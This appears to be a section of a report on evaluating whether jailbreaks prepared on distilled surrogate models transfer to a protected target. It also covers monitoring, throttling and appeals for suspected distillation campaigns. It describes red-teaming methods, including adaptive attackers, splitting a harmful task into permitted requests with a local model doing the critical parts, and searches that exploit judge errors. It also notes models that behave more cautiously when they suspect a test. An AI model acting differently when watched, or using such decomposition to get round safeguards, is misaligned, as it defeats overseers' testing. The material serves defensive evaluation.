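The simplest automatic judge searches each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the answer as a successful jailbreak if it finds none. This inflates success rates, because an answer can contain none of these phrases and still be harmless. It may be based on a misreading of the request, be nonsense, or begin with an agreement to help and then give only general remarks.

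Angell and colleagues used StrongREJECT instead, a judge that Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024. It gives a language model the original harmful request, without the jailbreak, and the target's answer. The language model then scores from 0 to 1 how harmful and helpful the answer is as a response to the request. An answer that agrees to help but contains nothing relevant scores 0. If the jailbreak makes the target encode its answer, the test team has to decode the answer before the judge scores it.

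A harmful answer from a jailbroken model may be less useful than one from an unprotected model. Angell and colleagues cite *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić et al., 2025), which found that jailbreaks can substantially reduce a model's capabilities. A provider can measure this loss by applying the same jailbreaks to difficult but harmless questions with known answers. If the target normally gets 80% right and a jailbreak reduces this to 40%, an attacker has good reason to doubt the harmful instructions it gives. The loss also matters when comparing students, because jailbreaks prepared on a distilled student could succeed more often but make the answers less accurate.

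*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports that language-model judges both miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones, and that no known judging method clearly agrees best with people. *AlcaTRAz* checks its judge, which scores answers from 0 to 10, against five human annotators. A provider should check its judge the same way on answers from its own target model, including some produced by jailbreaks prepared on distilled students.

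For some tasks, a provider can check the outcome instead of the wording. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the attacker works in an isolated environment with a specific goal, and a program checks whether it succeeded. Another grader looks for runs that passed the check by cheating. Checking outcomes works less well for dangerous chemistry or biology, where testing the instructions could itself be dangerous.

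### Asking more than once

A model may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. Angell and colleagues note that GPT-4's answers varied even at a temperature of zero, which should remove randomness. Testing each jailbreak only once is therefore unreliable, and success rates from different studies are hard to compare if one averages over attempts and another takes the best of many.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* shows how much this matters. It tested several models on 100 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer within the number of attempts allowed.

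| Model | 5 attempts | 15 attempts | 36 attempts | 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% |

For Vicuna, asking more often raised the success rate by 40 percentage points. If a test allowed the distilled students' jailbreaks more attempts than the controls', evaluators could easily mistake this effect for better transfer.

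The plain requests also serve as a control for the jailbreaks. With five attempts, none of three well-known persona jailbreaks got a harmful answer from GPT-4o, while 7% of the plain requests did, so those jailbreaks were less effective than using no jailbreak.

A provider can collect ten answers to each jailbreak and use them to estimate the result for any smaller number of attempts. If $r$ of the ten answers are harmful, the chance that $k$ of them, picked at random, include at least one harmful answer is

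$$1 - \binom{10-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{10}{k}$$

If two of ten answers are harmful, the estimated chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 20% with one attempt and 78% with five. If the provider suspends an account after five blocked requests, the figure for five attempts is more realistic than the figure for ten.

Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as harmful, and its errors are independent. If the test counts the best of ten answers, about 18% of requests will appear to succeed even if the target never gives a harmful answer. People should therefore read every apparent success in the test with all safeguards on, where real successes are rare. The model-alone test would produce too many answers for people to read them all. Four student models, each trained three times at each of four query budgets, plus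 the four undistilled models, would make 52 students. Ten answers to each of 300 requests per student would total 156,000.

### How certain the results are

In the invented results above, 60 of 300 requests (20%) succeeded before distillation and 90 (30%) after it. Chance could explain part of the difference. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% confidence interval is

$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

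where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates before and after distillation and $n$ is the number of requests in each set. This gives 10 percentage points plus or minus 6.9, so the real gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The provider can be fairly confident that distillation helped, but not whether it helped a little or a lot.

Using the same 300 requests before and after distillation usually narrows the interval. Some requests are easy to jailbreak with any student and others are hard with all of them. When both tests use the same requests, this variation largely cancels out, and only the requests whose result changed affect the estimate. The successes might divide like this:

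| | Succeeds after distillation | Fails after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds before distillation** | 50 | 10 |
| **Fails before distillation** | 40 | 200 |

If $b$ is the number of requests that succeed only after distillation and $c$ the number that succeed only before it, the interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 40$ and $c = 10$, this is 10 points plus or minus 4.5, or about 5.5 to 14.5.

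Pairing works only if the provider counts every request in both tests. Angell and colleagues scored transfer only for jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate, and the set of jailbreaks that qualified changed during distillation. Their score measures how well an attacker's best candidates transfer. For a paired test, the provider should count a request as a failed attack if the search found no strong jailbreak for it.

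Each request counts only once in these calculations, because answers to the same jailbreak resemble one another. Ten answers to each of 300 requests are not 3,000 independent tests. Near-identical requests aren't independent either, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* notes that an early public collection of harmful requests contained duplicates.

The intervals also apply only to the students tested. Suppose three students from different families gain 4, 10 and 16 points. The average is again 10, but a 95% interval for the average gain across similar students runs from about −5 to 25. Testing more requests would hardly narrow it, so a provider that wants to know about attackers in general needs to test more students.

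A test with no successes only puts an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no success in 300 independent attempts is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so 0 successes out of 300 is consistent with a rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 different jailbreaks would have a 63% chance that at least one works. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the provider would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

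Low success rates also make it hard to measure the effect of distillation when all the safeguards are on. If distillation raised the success rate from 1% to 1.5%, an unpaired test would need about 7,700 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Most providers will have to estimate the effect of distillation by testing the model alone, and use the test with safeguards mainly to estimate an upper limit on the harm.

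### Letting the attacker respond to the defence

Testing with a fixed set of jailbreaks measures how the target handles attacks designed for other systems, but a real attacker would change the attack after seeing it fail. Libon and colleagues describe several kinds of defence that researchers tested against attacks that did not adapt, and that stronger, adaptive attacks later broke. Their examples include defences against altered images, tools that protect artists' work from AI imitation, and jailbreak defences, for which they cite a 2025 evaluation.

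*The Distillation Game* (2026) treats the problem as a contest between a teacher that must keep its answers useful and a student that adapts. The same idea applies to transfer. Write $T(d, a)$ for the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$. The provider wants the defence that does best against the strongest attack the budgets allow:

$$\min_d \max_a\, T(d, a)$$

A test with one fixed attack gives a single value of $T$, which is at most the maximum. Suppose a fixed attack succeeds 5% of the time against defence A and 8% against defence B, but after some adaptation it succeeds 40% of the time against A and 12% against B. Defence B is the much better choice, even though it looked worse in the first test.

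The simulated attacker should be able to adapt to the provider's defenses at each stage. For example, it can clean altered answers before training on them, or revise a blocked jailbreak using only what a customer would see. It must stay within the budgets the provider set at the start. The attacker should also develop its methods on one set of requests and face a new set in the final test, or the results will partly reflect tuning to particular requests.

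OpenAI tested the protections for hidden reasoning in its deployed models with automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses. The rate at which the attackers recovered the reasoning fell from 54.0% to 0.2%. OKDIARIO reports that the test used six different attacker models, which makes the result less dependent on how any one of them attacks. The test didn't measure how well jailbreaks transfer from a surrogate.

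An automated attacker can also learn from experience. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained by having it repeatedly attack other models while they learned to defend themselves. It mainly practised prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as web pages or emails, and it found a type of attack its developers had not seen before. A provider could train a similar attacker to prepare jailbreaks on surrogates. The provider would then need a different attacker for the final test, because a target trained against one attacker may have learned to resist only that attacker's methods.

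### What developers' published tests cover

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes an adaptive test in which a language model without safety training plays the attacker and can call the protected target up to 400 times. It can see when the safeguards have blocked a request, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anthropic ran the test eight times for each model and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Because Anthropic had changed some of the tasks since its previous report, it also retested three older models to keep the comparison fair.

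Outside companies also tested the safeguards. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek useful answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which could serve good or bad purposes. It succeeded on none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. Even if the harmful questions were a fair sample of what attackers ask, the earlier calculation shows that no successes in 100 is consistent with a success rate of up to about 3%.

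Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on software with publicly known flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable alone. In four sessions it produced a complete working attack, but only by dividing the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and using a less capable local model for the critical parts. A transfer test would miss this method, because the local model did some of the harmful work instead of serving as a practice target.

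None of the safeguard tests in the card used a surrogate distilled from Fable. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the next version before release, and Help Net Security's account of that version doesn't mention a distilled surrogate either. The UK institute's earlier attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters relied on hundreds of thousands of queries to the live systems. Developers and institutes don't publish everything they do, so some may already test with distilled surrogates.

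OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also bases its claim of greater robustness on jailbreak testing inside and outside the company. The refusal rates show a large improvement, but they don't show how useful the answers to the other 8.5% of requests were, or whether an attacker could raise that share by practising on a copy.

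Adding a surrogate to a test like Anthropic's would be fairly simple. The provider could give one attacker a distilled student to practise on before its 400 calls, a second attacker an undistilled student, and a third no student at all. If the first attacker needed far fewer calls to succeed than the other two, account suspensions would offer less protection than the existing test suggests.

### How a test can give the wrong answer

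- **The students are too small.** Angell suspects that a student's size limits how much it gains from distillation. A provider that tests only small students may find little improvement in transfer and wrongly conclude that larger ones would do no better. It should test several sizes, and if transfer is still rising at the largest, treat the result as a minimum.

- **The students belong to the provider's own model family.** Distilling one Llama model into a smaller one barely changed their similarity, probably because they were already alike. In such a test, the distilled and undistilled students could produce equally good jailbreaks, and distillation would appear harmless. An outsider's model, which starts out less similar, might gain much more.

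- **The search and the final scoring use the same judge.** The search will then favour jailbreaks that exploit the judge's mistakes, and the final score will count those mistakes as successes. A different judge should do the final scoring, and preferably not the model under test. In one of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, each model judged whether its own attacks had used the intended flaw.

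- **The provider switches off safeguards or other features and forgets what it has changed.** A high success rate against the model alone doesn't mean that attackers can get harmful help from the full system. The *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* researchers turned off the target models' reasoning to make their comparison fair, but customers may use the same models with reasoning on, and the results could differ.

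- **The target recognises the test.** According to Help Net Security, both versions of Claude 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. A model that behaves more cautiously when it suspects a test will make jailbreaks appear less effective than they are. Placing test requests among realistic customer conversations may reduce this effect, but the provider should check whether the model's reasoning still mentions a test.

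## Acting on an alarm without harming legitimate customers

A monitor can be very accurate and still flag more innocent accounts than guilty ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has one million accounts and 500 of them are colluding in campaigns. The monitor catches 90% of the colluding accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so it flags 450 guilty accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. Only about 31% of the flagged accounts are guilty, so a provider that banned them all would mostly be banning honest customers.

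In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of accounts are colluding, and the test catches a fraction $s$ of those and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest, then

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Catching all 500 colluding accounts would raise the share of flagged accounts that are guilty only from 31% to 33%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 82%. Human review before a ban also helps by removing false positives. If reviewers cleared 95% of the innocent accounts and mistakenly cleared 10% of the guilty ones, about 455 accounts would remain, 89% of them guilty. At 15 minutes per account, the review would take about 360 hours.

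Khilar estimates that multi-outlier selection, one of the query-only monitors, would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week in a population of 100,000, or 0.16%, so the 0.1% in this example is not pessimistic.

### Choosing a response

While reviewers investigate, a provider has to decide what to do with the flagged accounts. Let $p$ be the probability that an account is guilty, $B$ the benefit of a response if it is, and $C$ the harm if it isn't. The response is worthwhile if $pB > (1-p)C$. If $p$ is 31%, the benefit has to be more than 2.2 times the harm. That rules out suspending a business that depends on the model, but the provider can still watch the account more closely. If $p$ is 89%, the benefit only has to exceed about an eighth of the harm.

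| Response | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the account | Doesn't disrupt service, and produces more evidence | The attacker keeps collecting answers |
| Verify identity | Honest customers can clear themselves | Causes delay, requires personal data, and may fail against stolen identities |
| Throttle | Slows collection at once and is easy to reverse | Can break a customer's product |
| Alter outputs | The attacker may not notice | Honest customers may not notice either |
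| Suspend | Stops the account completely | Does the most harm if the alarm is wrong |
| Share indicators | Helps other providers find the same campaign | Can spread a mistake to other providers |

How long a provider can watch suspicious accounts before limiting them depends on how fast the accounts collect answers. Khilar's simulated campaigns sent about 1,640 queries a week, so a two-day review would let through about 470 more queries, less than 1% of the 52,000 answers that Angell and colleagues used to train each surrogate. At the peak rate of the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, an attacker would collect all 52,000 in 25 minutes. Traffic that fast justifies a temporary limit before anyone reviews it.

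Throttling has the opposite weakness. A daily cap could stop an online shop's customer-service tool by mid-morning without affecting a slow campaign at all.

Altering outputs on weak evidence could especially harm people who evaluate models. They might publish scores that are too low, or report flaws that other customers never encounter.

Suspension can also help a provider in court. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) explains that breaking a company's terms of service does not usually violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but using false accounts or proxies to regain access after a suspension might.

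Before suspending anyone, the provider should look for related accounts. In one of Khilar's simulations, an attacker got an early version of the monitor to flag only five of the campaign's 50 accounts. Banning those five would have left the attacker with the other 45. The trick failed against hollowed selection, the most robust of Khilar's methods.

### Throttling at random to see whether work moves

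A provider can also use throttling to test whether accounts are working together. If it slows down a suspicious group and other accounts take over the work, both groups probably have the same operator. But traffic changes all the time, so the other accounts might have become busier anyway. Khilar proposes choosing the throttled weeks at random, which lets the provider calculate how likely such a shift would be by chance.

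1. The provider chooses the group to throttle, the other accounts to watch and the measurement it will use, all before the test begins.
2. For each of 12 weeks, it decides at random whether to throttle the group, with at least one week of each kind. This allows $2^{12} - 2 = 4{,}094$ possible schedules.
3. It measures how much more traffic on the suspicious subject the watched accounts send when the group is throttled, either in the same week or in the week after.
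4. It calculates what the difference would have been under every other schedule, using the same traffic.

Suppose the watched accounts sent 300 more queries in throttled weeks, and only 20 of the 4,094 schedules give a difference at least that large. If throttling had no effect on those accounts, a difference this large would occur about 0.5% of the time. The calculation stays valid however much ordinary traffic drifts, because an attacker can't influence the provider's random choices.

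Khilar simulated the test on WildChat conversations. In 120 runs where throttling had no effect on the watched accounts, the test gave one false alarm at the 1% level. When the throttled group contained about half of a campaign's accounts, and the campaign moved its work to its other accounts by the following week, the test detected the move every time. Campaigns that dropped the work instead of moving it lost 40% of their output.

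The test is much worse at distinguishing a campaign from a legitimate team with backup accounts. Khilar simulated a team of 20 accounts that shared a queue of work, so when the provider slowed half of them, the rest took over. The test raised an alarm in 82–98% of runs. If the groups tested included ten such teams for every campaign, and the test flagged 90% of the teams and every campaign, only one alarm in ten would be correct. An alarm shows that accounts are connected, but the provider still has to find out why.

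The test also harms customers unconnected to the campaign. At the accuracy Khilar measured in populations of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts, a provider would throttle about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected. Twelve weeks is a long time to let a campaign continue. A provider could switch the throttle daily instead of weekly, but Khilar didn't test whether that would work as well.

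Khilar also tried a milder version, in which each answer ended with one of four equally suitable follow-up suggestions, chosen at random. If one account asks a question that the provider suggested only to another, the two accounts may be sharing answers. When a simulated campaign took 10% of its later questions from these suggestions, the provider detected it within four weeks in 62% of runs. The provider never detected a campaign that used a fixed list of questions, and it flagged legitimate teams that shared answers just as often as it flagged campaigns.

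### Customers who look like distillers

Customers who run a benchmark before buying access can set off a query-only monitor. When Khilar split a school mathematics benchmark across three or ten simulated accounts, the two-scale test raised an alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as it did for distillation. In the final evaluation on later data, the rate was 87–88%.

Better analysis of the questions may not distinguish campaign accounts from ordinary ones. Khilar screened accounts by how predictably they moved from topic to topic, hoping to keep campaign accounts for further checks and remove the rest. One version kept only 13% of the campaign accounts but all of the benchmark accounts.

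Other legitimate uses besides benchmarking can also look like distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists common ways of extracting training data from a model, such as having it critique a chain of reasoning or explain how it graded another model's answers. It notes that all of these methods also have benign uses. For example, a developer who uses one model to check another's work may send exactly the same requests as a distiller.

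Some customers distil models with permission under their contracts, and their queries can look the same as those of an unauthorised campaign. A provider should therefore record the permission with the account, including which models it covers and how much the customer may collect, and make sure reviewers can see it.

Safety researchers could also be banned because they deliberately send jailbreaks and harmful requests. Anthropic and OpenAI exempted the UK AI Security Institute's accounts from bans, but a small university group without such an agreement might lose access halfway through a study, or avoid testing the model at all.

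**Researcher access programmes** can help both groups. Applicants could register their accounts and state the kind of test, its likely size and its likely dates, and the provider could exempt those accounts from automatic suspension. In the opening example, if 300 of the 1,000 innocent flagged accounts belonged to registered evaluators, excluding them would raise the share of flagged accounts that are guilty from 31% to 39%.

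Exemptions also attract attackers, as Anthropic found with its security research programme. A safer exemption would keep logging on and cover only the work the researcher described, so someone registered to study jailbreaks who started collecting thousands of everyday answers would still trigger a review. Exemptions should also be open to researchers outside famous institutions, since many of the people who need them work elsewhere.

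Providers can correct some of the remaining mistakes through appeals. Xataka reports that Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. If only 1% of those decisions were wrong, Anthropic blocked 114,000 accounts by mistake.

For an appeal to be useful, someone who didn't make the original decision has to review it, and the customer has to know enough about the provider's suspicions to respond. The provider can explain them without revealing its detection methods. For example, if it told a company "Your accounts sent many similar mathematics questions," the company could reply with the name of the benchmark it was running. If the customer has a live product, the provider could restore limited service until it decides the appeal.

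Successful appeals are a bad measure of how often a provider makes mistakes, because many wrongly banned customers never appeal. Suppose the provider in the opening example banned all 1,450 flagged accounts, and a fifth of the 1,000 innocent owners appealed and won. The provider would reverse 200 bans and might conclude that 14% had been wrong, when the true figure was 69%. Thoroughly investigating a random sample of bans would give a much better estimate.

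### The privacy cost of monitoring everyone

A query-only monitor has to process every customer's queries, because it detects unusual activity by comparing it with normal activity. Khilar warns that pooling this data can create side channels, which are ways to learn private information from how a system behaves. For example, one customer might learn what others are asking about by observing which of its own queries raise an alarm.

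The monitor uses embeddings instead of the original text, but anyone who has an account's embeddings can still find out whether its owner has asked about topics such as cancer treatment or divorce.

A provider can limit how much data it keeps. Khilar's method compares each account with the previous four weeks of traffic, but from older weeks it needs only the monitor's scores, not the questions, so the provider could delete everything else from those weeks. However, it could not then check whether a slow campaign had corrupted the old data, or recalculate the scores after improving the monitor.

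Providers can also restrict who may read customers' questions, and allow this only after an alarm. In a pilot that let Stanford, Oxford and the research organisation METR study how people use Claude, Anthropic had its legal and privacy teams review the analyses and excluded all data from business and API customers. A provider monitoring for distillation can't exclude API customers, because they are the people it most needs to watch.

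### The dispute over Claude Code's hidden signals

In June 2026, users discovered that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had been secretly marking some of the requests it sent. The Decoder traces the discovery to a Reddit post, which said the feature had been there since a version released on 2 April. A web developer's independent examination, *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026), showed that the program checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, and whether requests went through a server associated with Chinese companies, AI laboratories or resellers. It recorded the results by changing the punctuation in the sentence that gave the model the date.

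The check affected only people who connected to Anthropic through another server. These include resellers, but also companies with internal gateways and researchers with unusual set-ups. Thereallo thought it reasonable for Anthropic to look for resellers and distillers and didn't consider the feature malicious, but objected to hiding it in a tool that can read users' files and run commands on their computers. Thereallo suggested sending the same information in a documented field and mentioning it in the release notes.

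Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed that the company had added the code in March as an "experiment" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He added that Anthropic had since developed stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the code (Belanger, 2026, *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*). Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported the withdrawal on 1 July. Two days later, *Alibaba to ban Claude Code in workplace over alleged backdoor risks* (Baptista and Pan, 2026) reported that Alibaba would ban staff from using Claude Code at work.

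Secrecy can help a provider, because attackers can change whatever they know it is checking. But Thereallo argued that a serious attacker could easily have defeated these particular checks, so they would mostly have identified honest developers. The checks also stayed secret for only about three months. A provider can disclose that it collects time zones and server addresses without publishing the list of suspicious servers or explaining how it weighs each signal. Time zones are weak evidence anyway, because a computer's location doesn't show what its owner is doing.

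### Sharing warnings with other companies

When one provider bans a campaign, the operator can move to another. Providers can respond by sharing indicators, such as server addresses, prompt templates and payment patterns. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum.

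The forum's members, which also include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers three kinds of information: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as likely attackers and their methods, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they receive only to improve safety and security. The forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples.

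For attacks prepared on a surrogate, the jailbreaks may be the most useful thing for companies to share with each other. A jailbreak that transferred from a surrogate to one company's model may also work on another's, and a warning would let the other company block it before anyone tries it there. Companies can also share a jailbreak without accusing anyone, so they don't risk harming a legitimate customer by mistake.

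Sharing account details is riskier. If the provider in the opening example sent other companies its whole list of flagged accounts, about 1,000 innocent customers could lose access to several services at once. The provider should share details only after review, state how confident it is, set an expiry date and tell every recipient if an appeal succeeds. Legal uncertainty also discourages sharing, since competitors who jointly refuse to serve a customer may violate antitrust law. Sokhansanj recommends a narrow exemption from that law for this purpose.

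The US government offers another channel. According to ASIS International, the White House said in April that it would warn companies about foreign distillation campaigns, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices. The same month, a House committee advanced a bill that, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, would create a public list of the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Being wrongly listed would be far more serious than losing an account, so naming an entity should require much stronger evidence than a monitor's alarm.

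Critics note that warnings about distillation also serve the companies' commercial interests. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* cites an estimate by US authorities that distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in lost revenue. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that Anthropic was asking the government for protection against Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Anthropic also argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, because extracting capabilities at scale requires advanced chips.

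Sokhansanj argues that distillation isn't theft, because it doesn't copy the model's weights or code, and that giving companies new rights over their models' outputs would protect them from legitimate competition. Sokhansanj also doubts that distillation explains much of China's progress, because DeepSeek built some of the country's strongest models while Anthropic had attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to it. That example is now weaker, since Xataka reports that Anthropic's September publication attributed to DeepSeek 12.1 million requests relayed over about two weeks.

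The companies reply that copying is also a safety problem. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted by Belanger, called distillation attacks "a serious threat to national security." The spokesperson said the attacks undermine safety standards across the industry, and that the company therefore speaks openly about them and works with other laboratories and the government. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a copy can gain a model's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards.

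The commercial motive behind these warnings is a good reason to have someone else check them, though it doesn't make them false. Sokhansanj suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities or removes safeguards, and whether public models already offer the same help. Critics and companies disagree much less about what to do in the meantime. Sokhansanj also wants companies to share information about fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, and to take legal action against people who use them to get around a ban.
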